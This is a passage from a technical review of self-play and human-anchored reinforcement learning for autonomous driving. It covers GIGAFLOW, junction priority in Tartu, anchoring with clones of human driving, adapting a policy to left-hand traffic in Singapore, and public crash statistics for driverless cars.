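| **SMART, cloned from human driving** | 33.3 | 27.7 | 37.7 |

The self-play policy scores about a third lower in log replay than among other self-play agents, whereas the clone does better in log replay than in either of the other settings. The test itself probably explains part of the clone's advantage, because the replayed cars left room for the recorded driver and a clone tends to do what that driver did.

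Longer training did not close the gap. After 100 billion steps, self-play policies almost never caused collisions with each other, but their collision rate among IDM cars was about ten times as high and had not steadily fallen. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that these policies overfit to their training partners. That is a serious weakness, but IDM cars do not follow human conventions either, so the result does not show how well the policies would drive among people.

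The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge instead scores how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. The policy drives each scene 32 times, and the score reflects how probable the recorded values are given those runs. It combines nine measurements covering speed, acceleration, turning, distances to other road users and the road edge, time to collision, collisions and leaving the road. On Distelzweig and colleagues' busy scenes, recorded driving scored 0.80 and random actions 0.41. SMART scored 0.74, IDM 0.67 and the self-play policy 0.64.

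None of the nine measurements records who gave way to whom. In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also point out that the score measures agreement with the logs, not whether the behaviour is valid. A safe manoeuvre can lower the score if the recorded driver chose a different one.

### GIGAFLOW

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that driving policies may not need human data. The paper's simulator, GIGAFLOW, ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles. One policy drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

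The cars trained on eight synthetic maps with 136 km of lanes in total. The simulator randomly stretched, skewed and mirrored the maps. Each car started at a random place and drove to random destinations. It earned reward for reaching its destinations, keeping to the centre of the lane and pointing along it. It received penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights or stop signs, driving in reverse, and harsh acceleration.

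Each simulated driver had its own random weights for these terms, so some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a rare few drove against traffic. The policy received the weights of the car it was driving but not those of other cars, so it had to cope with drivers whose habits it could not know in advance. Fictitious co-play gets similar variety from many separately trained partners, whereas here a single network plays every driver.

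Without further training, the policy beat the best earlier specialist on each of three benchmarks. On the nuPlan benchmark, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine to invalid starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles that ran traffic lights. On Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged only 5 to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. When copies of the policy set to drive safely shared the road, a car averaged more than 3 million km between incidents.

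These results are strong evidence that the policy can drive well, but weaker evidence that it follows human conventions. The other vehicles in nuPlan and Waymax were versions of IDM, which brake for whatever is in front of them, so they would often make room for a car that pulled out when it should have waited. nuPlan's scoring also ignores red-light violations. The policy scored 0.62 on the 2023 version of the Waymo realism score, higher than several models trained on human driving, but that score does not cover right of way either.

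nuPlan includes places with left-hand and right-hand traffic, and the same policy handles both. The policy observes each lane's direction, and the reward favours following that direction. Unlike Other-Play, which relabels the sides separately for each agent, GIGAFLOW gives all the cars in a world the same mirrored map, so they can all tell from the lanes which side to drive on.

The training reward also explicitly penalizes running red lights. But Cusumano-Towner and colleagues saw behaviour that no reward term describes, such as zipper merging, in which cars from two lanes take turns where the lanes join. Agents may learn this easily through self-play because taking turns works for any group of drivers who all want to get through.

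### Right of way in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tested individual conventions much more directly. They hope to deploy a self-play policy in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. Their method otherwise resembles GIGAFLOW's, including the randomized driver types.

The researchers' reward penalizes crossing a red light but has no term for stop lines. The map marks stop signs and yield signs with the same kind of line, and a car at a yield sign has to stop only if another vehicle has priority. Since yield signs are much more common in Tartu, the researchers did not want to penalize every car that crossed a line without stopping.

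They then built scenarios on the map to test their policy. In the junction tests, the policy drove both cars, which would have collided at constant speed.

| Situation | Scenarios | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car has to turn but starts in the wrong lane | 128 | Moved to the correct lane first in 127 |
| Main-road car meets a side-road car that has a stop line | 63 | No collisions. The main-road car gave way in 59% and the side-road car in 41% |
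| Same junctions with the stop lines hidden | 63 | The same car gave way in 62 |
| Pedestrian waits at a crosswalk | 64 | Stopped in 39% |
| Pedestrian walks across | 64 | Stopped in 14%, passed behind in 71%, passed in front in 15% |

At the junction, the cars coordinated well enough to resolve all 63 conflicts safely, but they often broke the local rule that the side-road car should wait. The 59% to 41% split in which car gave way gives no evidence that priority mattered. If each car had been equally likely to give way, a split at least this uneven would arise about one time in five.

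However, hiding the stop lines changed which car gave way in only one case, so the order was not simply random. Something other than the stop lines must have determined it, perhaps the shape of the junction or small differences in speed and distance. As in the earlier junction game, either car can go first at an equilibrium.

Longer training might lead the cars to use the stop line, since it is a convenient way to decide who waits. But they could learn either that the car at the line waits or that it goes first. Both rules prevent collisions among copies, so the reward does not favour the correct one.

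A person driving on Tartu's main roads would expect cars on side roads to wait. The policy's results in CARLA, a simulator with rule-based traffic, give some indication of what it would do if that person kept going, which the junction tests do not show. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62% of them, the policy did not need to respond to another vehicle. In 24%, it gave way but stopped before or after the sign, and in 14% it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

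The policy also got stuck in CARLA when it pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved out of the way. Sisask and colleagues say one likely reason for the policy's low scores is that it relied too heavily on other drivers to cooperate.

The excellent result for turning lanes has a simpler explanation. During training, each car follows waypoints along a route that the map permits and is rewarded for passing within 1 to 3 metres of each one. A car in the wrong lane would often miss them. When a right turn was coming up, the policy usually changed lanes almost immediately, but for left turns it waited until 1 to 3 seconds before the turn.

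At crosswalks, the policy avoided walking pedestrians more reliably than it stopped for waiting ones. The pedestrians used in training followed fixed paths and never responded to cars, so cars and pedestrians could not develop a shared convention. Passing behind a pedestrian is efficient if the pedestrian never changes pace, but a real one might hesitate or step back.

Some of the policy's red-light violations came from a flaw in the reward, like the earlier example of cars that drive in reverse. In the training simulator, the red line covers only the lane that enters the junction, so a car can avoid the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. The policy did this in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers reviewed in CARLA. Most of the others arose because CARLA and the training simulator define a violation differently. A penalty that covers the whole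 junction would remove the incentive to drive around the line. This kind of loophole doesn't explain the priority results, because the reward contained nothing about priority.

It is less clear how far these failures apply to self-play in general, because the policy was much weaker than GIGAFLOW's. It scored 29 out of 100 on one set of CARLA routes, where GIGAFLOW scored 93, and it collided in 2.20% of Waymax scenarios, compared with 0.43% for GIGAFLOW. Its network was about a tenth of the size and trained on 57 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500. CARLA's maps were also new to it, whereas GIGAFLOW had trained on variants of them.

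GIGAFLOW had almost no stop-sign violations in CARLA. A penalty for running stop signs could explain this, but Sisask and colleagues found conflicting statements in the GIGAFLOW paper about rewards at stop lines. If there was no such penalty, the policy may have learned to stop because of greater scale. Sisask and colleagues also cannot explain why GIGAFLOW so rarely ran red lights with what appears to be a very similar penalty.

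### Pedestrians, cyclists and highways

Chang and colleagues trained cars, pedestrians and cyclists together by self-play, so that all three could learn to respond to one another. Each type had its own physics and reward. Pedestrians lost reward for being on the road outside a crosswalk, cyclists gained reward for riding near the edge, and cars received a double penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

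SHRED, which uses no human demonstrations, scored 0.721 on the 2024 version of the Waymo metric. Two methods that anchor self-play to human driving, SPACeR and HR-PPO, scored 0.717 and 0.690, and an improved version of SMART scored 0.752. SHRED matched the anchored methods, which supports the case that human data may be unnecessary for realistic movement.

This work is weaker evidence that human conventions emerge by themselves, because the designers wrote several of them into the reward. Human driving also influenced the reward indirectly, since the designers used 80,000 recorded scenes to set its limits on comfortable acceleration. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that right-of-way conventions and traffic rules may not emerge if the simulator and reward do not capture them.

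One of their experiments also suggests that the realism score is not very sensitive to conventions. They gave every type of road user the cars' reward, so pedestrians no longer lost reward for walking in the road. The pedestrians' realism score fell only from 0.724 to 0.711.

Training with partners that can react improved the cars' driving. SHRED scored 67.5 on InterPlan, a benchmark with jaywalking pedestrians, roadworks and other difficult situations. A version trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists scored 54.2. This fits the Tartu results, where the policy was trained only with pedestrians that did not react to it.

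Highways have fewer kinds of conflict, and self-play transferred well from one set of highways to another. Qiu and colleagues trained a policy on artificial traffic on 22 American highway maps, then tested it on 512 recorded scenes from German highways. The policy reached its goal without causing a collision in 96.3% of cases, compared with 26.6% for an earlier self-play method. Over five seconds, its cars were an average of 2.4 metres from the recorded paths.

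The map and the reward contained most of what drivers needed to know in these scenes. The map provided the lanes, and the reward covered target speed, lane boundaries and at-fault collisions. Drivers in Germany must normally overtake on the left, but the reward didn't include this rule, so a car that passed on the right could count as a complete success.

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) extended self-play to policies that drive from camera images. They first trained a GIGAFLOW-style policy on simplified scenes, then trained a camera-based policy to imitate it. On the harder part of a benchmark based on real images, the camera-based policy scored 96.0 out of 100 for driving in the correct direction and 98.9 for obeying traffic lights. The same network trained on human driving scored 91.9 and 98.6.

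Conventions in the map and reward can thus carry over from simplified scenes to camera images. The method uses no human demonstrations for the car, but it still relies on human data, because the training scenes came from recorded traffic, with pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights replayed from the logs.

### Where each convention comes from

The results so far suggest sorting road conventions by where a self-play policy could get the information it needs to follow them.

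| Source | Examples | What self-play learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Map** | Side of the road, lanes for turning | Usually the local convention |
| **Reward** | Stopping at red lights, crossing at crosswalks, cycling near the edge | Usually the rewarded behaviour, including any loopholes |
| **Neither** | Priority at junctions without lights, stopping for a waiting pedestrian, overtaking on the left | A workable habit that may differ from the local one |

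Putting a convention in the map is enough only if following it also increases the cars' reward. Lane directions meet this condition, but the stop lines in Tartu did not, because the cars could avoid collisions equally well without them. Priority therefore belongs in the last row even though the map contained the stop lines.

Self-play can sometimes find a human convention without help from either source, as it did with zipper merging. This is most likely when the convention solves a problem all drivers share and has few good alternatives. Priority at a junction, by contrast, has an obvious alternative, which is to let the other car go first.

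Developers can add some conventions from the last row to the reward. For example, Sisask and colleagues suggest penalizing cars that drive past pedestrians waiting to cross. Priority is harder to reward because they have found no general way for a program to determine whether a car has yielded at a stop line. For such cases, they suggest combining self-play with human driving data, as Cornelisse and colleagues did.

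## Driving learned with human data as an anchor

Recordings of people driving show who goes first at a junction without lights, at least in common situations, and an anchor cloned from these recordings can bring that information into training. Since 2024, researchers have tried this with anchors made from amounts of data ranging from ten minutes to 52 days of recordings.

### The first anchored drivers

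*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) introduced Human-Regularized PPO. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Cornelisse and Vinitsky cloned an anchor policy from 30 minutes of human driving, split into 200 nine-second recordings, and added the reversed penalty, KL(anchor, learner), to self-play.

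The reward was deliberately simple. A car earned 1 point for coming within 2 metres of the recorded car's final position, and nothing otherwise. Cars that collided or left the road disappeared from the scene, so a car that collided lost only any chance it still had of earning the point. Any habit beyond reaching the goal, such as keeping a safe distance, had to come from the anchor or from practice with other cars.

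The table gives results on 10,000 unseen scenes. In log replay, the policy drove one randomly chosen car.

| Policy | Collisions when it drives every car | Collisions in log replay | Goals reached in log replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| **Self-play with anchor** | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
| **Clone alone** | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| **Anchored, trained among replayed cars** | 10.3% | 11.4% | 72.7% |

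The two self-play policies had similar collision rates when driving among their own copies, but among human drivers replayed from logs, the unanchored policy collided almost twice as often as the anchored one. A difference in general skill should have appeared in both tests, so the anchor probably made the policy more compatible with human driving. In the replay test, the clone collided about as often as the anchored policy but reached far fewer goals, partly because it left the road in 19% of scenes.

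The last row is mixed evidence for self-play. A car that trained among replayed human drivers had fewer collisions in log replay than one that trained among copies of itself, but it also reached fewer goals. Replayed cars cannot react to the learner, but it can still learn from them where and when people drive.

The anchor helped most where paths crossed. In log replay on the training scenes, unanchored cars collided 40% to 65% of the time when their path crossed at least one other. The anchored policy's collision rate was only 5 to 8 percentage points higher than in self-play, however many paths crossed. More than 70% of the recorded paths cross no other path, so overall averages understate the anchor's benefit at crossings.

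Both policies were still improving when training stopped, so some of the collisions happened because the policies hadn't finished learning. Cornelisse and Vinitsky reviewed the anchored policy's failures in log replay and attributed about 35% to the policy not anticipating a replayed driver, about 35% to unreachable goals and errors in the data, and about 25% to sharp turns.

### A traffic model as the anchor

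Thirty minutes of driving contain few difficult encounters. *SPACeR* used an anchor trained on far more data, a version of the cloned traffic model SMART that had learned from about 500,000 recorded scenes. The anchor receives the whole scene, while each learner observes only what is within 50 metres. The penalty is KL(learner, anchor), which is easy to compute because at every step the anchor gives a probability to each of the same 200 short movements that the learner chooses from.

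Anchoring raised the Waymo realism score from 0.710 to 0.741. A version of Human-Regularized PPO scored 0.716, and the anchor scored 0.766. The improvement was largest in speed, acceleration and turning, where the score rose from 0.327 to 0.411. The score for interactions with other road users rose less, from 0.751 to 0.779.

The quality of the anchor made surprisingly little difference. An anchor with a tenth of the parameters scored only 0.64 for realism, but the policy trained with it reached 0.73. With the anchor in place, removing the reward for reaching a goal slightly improved realism. *SPACeR* explains that cars that earn a reward on arrival and then vanish have an incentive to accelerate unnaturally.

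The experiments do not fully isolate the anchor's contribution. As Cornelisse and colleagues point out, even the unanchored policy could learn something from human behaviour, because pedestrians and cyclists in the main tests repeated recorded human paths during training. The realism score is also only a rough measure, since policies scored higher for repeating collisions that appeared in the recordings because of sensor noise.

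### Thirty minutes of driving and 20 billion steps

In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues tested how much human data an anchor needs, using a simulator that ran about 200 times as fast as the one used in 2024. Each policy trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. A car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The penalty was again KL(anchor, learner), with λ fixed at 0.075.

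The four anchors were cloned from 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving, respectively. All the demonstrations came from Waymo's own vehicle while an expert drove it by hand, because its recorded path is more accurate than those of the cars around it. The anchors therefore reflect one company's trained drivers, who may drive more carefully than the public.

The clones were poor drivers, and self-play supplied most of the driving skill. When the 30-minute clone drove every car, only 28% of trips reached the goal without a collision or a car leaving the road. A policy anchored to that clone succeeded on 97% of trips, as did an unanchored policy.

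The next table gives results in log replay on 10,000 unseen scenes. SMART, which learned from 52 days of recordings, is included for comparison.

| Policy | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| **10-minute anchor** | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| **30-minute anchor** | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| **3-hour anchor** | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
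| **30-hour anchor** | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| **SMART** | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of demonstrations cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and 60 times as much data did not reduce them further. But anchored policies left the road about twice as often as the unanchored one. The rates of all collisions and road departures add up to 3.3% without an anchor and 3.4% with the 30-minute anchor, so that anchor changed the kind of failure more than the number of failures. With 3 hours of data, the total falls to 2.8%.

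The road departures probably come from the clones' mistakes, which the reversed penalty never removes completely. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had already found that stronger anchoring led to more road departures.

The 10-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions but raised the total, because collisions that were not the policy's fault increased from 0.6% to 2.5%. One likely reason is that replayed cars run into any car that drives more slowly than the recorded driver did, whereas real drivers would often brake. But the 10-minute clone was the weakest of the four, and some of the slow driving may just have been hesitation.

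### How severe the collisions were

Cornelisse and colleagues also estimated the severity of each at-fault collision by the change in the tested car's velocity on impact:

Δv = 1.1 × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × closing speed

Here m₁ is the mass of the tested car and m₂ is the mass of whatever it hits. For two cars of equal mass, Δv is 55% of the closing speed. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when Δv is above 15 mph, which two such cars reach at a closing speed of about 27 mph.

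The share of collisions above that threshold fell from 23.3% without an anchor to 2.0% with one, and the highest Δv fell from 33 mph to 16 mph. Because anchored policies also caused fewer collisions, the number of severe ones fell from at least 40 per 10,000 scenes to about one. The share of collisions with Δv above 5 mph changed much less, from 62% to 57%.

This measure covers the danger to people inside the tested car. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 30 mph, the formula gives the car a Δv of only 1.6 mph. The severity figures therefore do not show whether anchoring made collisions with pedestrians less dangerous.

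### Difficult scenes and other drivers

Most recorded scenes require little coordination, so Cornelisse and colleagues picked the 200 in which the Waymo car's path crossed other paths most often. They ran each policy ten times per scene, with replayed human drivers and with rule-based IDM drivers. A trip counted as successful if the car reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Policy | At fault, replayed people | At fault, IDM drivers | Successful, replayed people | Successful, IDM drivers |
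|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 4.9% | 3.8% | 91% | 89% |
| **30-minute anchor** | 2.6% | 2.8% | 93% | 89% |
| **3-hour anchor** | 2.8% | 3.6% | 94% | 89% |
| **30-hour anchor** | 2.1% | 2.2% | 95% | 91% |

Anchored policies caused three to four times as many collisions here as in ordinary scenes. They no longer had a clear safety advantage over SMART, which was at fault in 2.7% of runs with replayed people. However, SMART completed only 43% of its trips successfully. Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable, because a replayed car sometimes cut in, leaving no room to react. The researchers suspect that nine-second training scenes also contain too few close interactions for the policies to practise on.

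SMART came closer to human driving on the Waymo realism score, with 0.755 compared with 0.725 for the policy with the 30-minute anchor and 0.680 for the unanchored one. But when one policy drove every car, SMART collided in 6.1% of cases and the anchored policy in 0.2%. A model can closely match the overall statistics of human driving and still occasionally make mistakes that people seldom make.

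Policies trained among replayed drivers had the lowest at-fault rates in log replay, 0.2% to 0.3%. When these policies drove every car, their rates were higher, at 0.8% to 1.2%. They had learned to drive around cars that never react, which is useful in log replay but less useful on a road. A very low at-fault rate in log replay is therefore not enough to show that a policy can coordinate with people.

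The variety of training scenes mattered even more than the demonstrations. In the difficult scenes, a policy with the 30-minute anchor but only 10 training scenes was at fault in 35% of runs, compared with 4.9% for the unanchored policy trained on 50,000 scenes. The 50,000 scenes came from 125 hours of recorded traffic, so the 30-minute figure in the study's main result covers only the human actions.

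### Another equilibrium or another goal?

Cornelisse and colleagues describe anchoring as a way to keep policies away from equilibria that are effective but unlike human behavior. But a policy can also behave strangely because its reward omits something people care about, as in the earlier example of drivers who kept right while driving in reverse.

The clearest difference between the policies was speed. Unanchored cars finished their trips in 3.8 seconds on average, while anchored cars took 6.4 seconds. The recorded drivers had taken up to nine seconds.

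This haste follows from the reward. In training, a reward t steps ahead counts 0.99^t as much as one now, so a goal is worth 0.68 points after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. If a car that collides loses 1 point and its chance of reaching the goal, it would gain from accepting up to 9 percentage points more risk of a collision to get the extra 0.16 points. Few people would accept that much risk to save less than three seconds.

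Driving at a human pace is therefore unlikely to be an equilibrium of the training game. Even if every other car drove like a person, a single car could gain by hurrying as long as the extra risk stayed below that limit. By contrast, keeping left is an equilibrium when every other car keeps left.

Measurements of the cars' paths also point to pace. Cornelisse and colleagues split each car's average distance from the recorded human path into two parts:

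| Policy | Ahead or behind | To the side |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 13.3 m | 2.4 m |
| **30-minute anchor** | 5.6 m | 1.3 m |

A car on the wrong side of the road would be off by a lane's width, typically 3 to 4 metres, for most of its trip. The average sideways error of 2.4 metres is too small for this to have been usual, though some cars may have done it. The researchers attribute most of the error to cars swerving around replayed traffic. Earlier results are similar. In the 2024 study, anchoring reduced the average speed error by nearly two-thirds, and *SPACeR* made its largest gains in how cars moved rather than in how they interacted.

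Haste and convention are partly linked, however, because the smallest gap a driver can safely use depends on what the other driver expects. Copies of a fast policy can learn to anticipate one another as they drive through narrow gaps, but a person would not expect such driving. In the researchers' videos, anchored cars kept greater distances, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions more than unanchored cars did. They may have learned human conventions about priority, or they may just have driven less hastily.

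The difficult scenes partly test whether the anchor only made cars more cautious. If it did, it should help about equally with any kind of traffic. The 30-minute anchor nearly halved at-fault collisions with replayed people but reduced them by only about a quarter with IDM drivers, where it also did not raise the share of successful trips. Some of the benefit may be specific to human driving, but this evidence is not conclusive, because IDM cars brake for anything in front of them, which makes hasty driving less dangerous.

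Two further experiments could show whether the unanchored policies collided because of different conventions or because of haste. One would pair unanchored policies from separate training runs. If they collided much more often with each other than with their own copies, they had settled on different conventions. The other would train an unanchored policy with a reward that gives no advantage for arriving early. If its collisions in log replay then fell to the anchored level, haste was the problem. Cornelisse and colleagues report neither experiment. On the present evidence, the anchor mainly supplied a missing preference about pace. Its effect on conventions seems smaller and is less certain.

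The answer affects whether a developer can safely fade out the penalty near the end of training. If the anchor replaces a missing part of the reward, the cars will speed up again once the penalty is gone. A developer can also correct the reward directly, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did in GIGAFLOW, though that took several reward terms.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky had raised the same open problem in 2024. They were unsure whether a KL penalty can make up for missing reward terms, and under what conditions data drawn from an equilibrium guarantee that training ends near that equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem resolves only a small part of the second question, and it does not apply to traffic where the recorded behaviour is not an equilibrium of the training game.

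### Moving to a city that drives on the other side

An anchor cloned in one city carries that city's habits, which may be wrong elsewhere. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, moved a policy from Boston, where people drive on the right, to Singapore, where they drive on the left. Their method, NOMAD, has three steps:

1. Clone a policy from 3,200 nine-second scenes in Boston, or eight hours of driving.
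2. Generate traffic on a map of Singapore. A program places cars in lanes, facing the direction of traffic, and gives each moving car a goal further along the connected lanes.
3. Continue training the clone by self-play in this traffic for a billion steps, with the original clone as the anchor.

The reward is 1 point for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The method uses no data on how people in Singapore drive except rough figures for traffic density and speed. In the experiments these figures came from Singapore logs, although traffic sensors or posted speed limits could supply them.

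The anchor in this case favours the wrong side of the road, but training can override it. Suppose the anchor keeps right 90% of the time, keeping left earns the goal reward of 1, and keeping right leads to a collision, with a reward of −0.75. With the reversed penalty and λ = 0.08, the value Wang and colleagues used, the learner keeps left 96% of the time. It gets the information about which side to use from the map's lane directions and the goals placed along them.

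| Policy tested in Singapore | Goals reached | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| **Boston clone** | 42% | 0.680 |
| **Clone of Singapore drivers** | 55% | 0.701 |
| **NOMAD, best versions** | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| **Self-play in Singapore without a clone** | about 99% | 0.65–0.70 |

Cars trained without human data reached the most goals, so the human data mainly improved realism. It did so even though it came from Boston, where people drive on the opposite side of the road from Singapore. Much of what makes driving look human, such as smooth acceleration and moderate speed, is presumably similar in both cities. Self-play only in Boston helped much less, which suggests that training on the Singapore map was essential.

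### How much the driving side mattered

Some of the Boston clone's failures in Singapore came from following the convention of driving on the right. In one scene, two cars approaching each other both drifted to their right and collided head-on after 3.3 seconds. After training with NOMAD, both stayed on the left and reached their goals. Singapore clones made the reverse mistake in Boston, where one drifted left into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on.

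In the Singapore crash, the same policy drove both cars, so they did not have conflicting conventions. They started on the left, as the map required, and collided while both were moving to the right. A car that had completed the move would still be in danger among local drivers who stayed on the left.

To isolate the effect of driving side, Wang and colleagues mirrored the map of Singapore so that its traffic kept right. The Boston clone reached 55.8% of goals in Boston, 42.3% in Singapore and 44.0% on the mirrored Singapore map. Mirroring Boston's map gave the Singapore clone a similarly small gain. NOMAD's gains were also similar between Boston and Pittsburgh, which both drive on the right. The researchers attribute most of the difficulty to differences in road layout, such as Singapore's narrower lanes.

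The causes of failure support this explanation. The Boston clone left the road in 36.0% of Singapore trips, collided in only 3.9%, and ran out of time in another 20.5%. NOMAD reduced these figures to 0.9%, 0.7% and 6.5%.

The test scenes contained little traffic, so the low collision rates do not show that driving on the wrong side is harmless. Half of the scenes had three vehicles or fewer at the start, and typically only half of the vehicles were moving. A car can drive on the wrong side for nine seconds in such a scene without meeting another vehicle. The success rate also measures only whether a car reaches its goal, so a car that collides can continue and still succeed.

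Light traffic also weakens a useful test of whether separately trained policies learn compatible conventions. Wang and colleagues paired NOMAD policies from five separate training runs and found that success rates differed from self-play by at most about half a percentage point. They credit the shared clone, which served as the starting point and anchor for every run. But the map also fixed the same driving side for every run, and policies with different habits about giving way would rarely have clashed in light traffic. The typical distance from a car to its nearest neighbour was 124 metres in the generated training scenes, compared with 27 metres in recorded traffic.

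NOMAD policies depended somewhat on cooperative partners. In log replay, they reached fewer goals among human drivers than among their own copies, although they still did much better than the original clones. The researchers suggest that manoeuvres such as merging failed when the other driver did not respond as a copy would have.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map alone does not capture local driving culture and social conventions. Adding human recordings from Singapore only modestly improved goals reached and realism further, but neither is a good measure of local customs. The realism score does not directly cover right of way, signalling, use of the horn or courtesy gestures. A policy could therefore learn from the map to keep left and score well in Singapore, yet still follow Boston's habits when another driver is waiting to merge.

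## Safety when conventions differ

Someone can get hurt when a self-driving car on a public road does something people don't expect, or when people do something the car cannot handle. The car may collide with a person who is driving normally for the area. It may respond badly to behavior that was rare in its training. Its developer may also approve it after tests in which the simulated drivers followed the wrong convention.

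### How a mismatch becomes a crash

Drivers who join a freeway expect the lane ahead to be moving. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in October 2025, after a routing error sent a driverless Waymo car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near San Francisco. The car stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it in just over two minutes. Then an SUV trying to do the same collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two of its passengers complained of back pain. The SUV's driver may have made a mistake, but the stopped car created the situation that led to the crash.

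The best-known failure in an off-path situation also happened in San Francisco, in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is often sensible, but Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) points out that a human driver would probably have stayed put.

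Two years later, in Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car. Here staying put was the mistake, so no simple rule about moving after a collision would have worked in both cases. Driving logs contain hardly any examples of either situation, but this alone does not explain why the software failed.

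The clearest example of false assurance is the policy that Sisask and colleagues trained for Tartu. Copies of the policy never collided with each other at junctions with stop lines, although the side-road car wrongly went first in 59% of cases. Suppose a developer approves the policy because of this result, and a side-road car running it then meets a human driver on the main road who expects side-road cars to wait. If neither car stops in time in one out of every 50 cases where the side-road car pulls out, about 1.2% of these meetings end in a crash. More tests with copies would not reveal the problem, and tests with rule-based drivers that brake for anything in front of them might not either.

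### What public crash records measure

There is no public evidence that any company in the records below trained its cars purely by self-play. The records can help show whether people and automated cars misjudge one another, but not which training method is responsible.

Comparisons of crash rates also need careful handling, because human drivers and the companies that run automated cars report crashes under different rules. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report automated cars' crashes since 2021. Until June 2025, this included almost any physical contact. Human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police, including a third of those with injuries. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph.

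Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with this difference by reading accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They found that 22% might have been reported. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

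The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to its summary of the study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The table compares its injury crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The totals are calculated from the published rates per mile.

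| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One vehicle into the back of another** | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| **Vehicles at an intersection** | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| **Sideways contact between vehicles** | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| **Single vehicle** | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| **Pedestrian** | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| **All types** | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

The intersection figures matter most for conventions about priority, because drivers who disagree about who goes first will often collide there. A 96% reduction suggests that dangerous disagreements between Waymos and people are infrequent. It does not show that Waymos follow local customs, because a car that gives way too readily can also avoid most of these collisions, while causing delays.

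Waymo's vehicles have about half as many rear-end crashes per mile as human drivers. Rear-end crashes still make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth in the human benchmark, because other types of crash have fallen even further. The higher share therefore doesn't show that Waymos are unusually likely to surprise the driver behind.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA, most of which do not publish their mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front 0.12 times as often as another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the ratio is 1. Teoh and colleagues' rates imply a similar ratio for Waymo, 0.15 (0.09 divided by 0.60).

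One common criticism is that many Waymos have no passengers, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious crashes involving driverless cars, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the original gap. They are less likely to explain Waymo's 82% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. According to The Verge Today, Waymo says its airbags also deploy when a car is empty.

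The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that Waymo has driven only about 0.004% of the distance that Americans drive in a year. Waymo answers that the uncertainty depends mainly on how many crashes its own cars have had. That is a good answer for common crashes, but Waymo's figures include only about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Three are enough to show a large overall reduction in such crashes, but too few to compare them by type.

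### Why other drivers hit automated cars from behind

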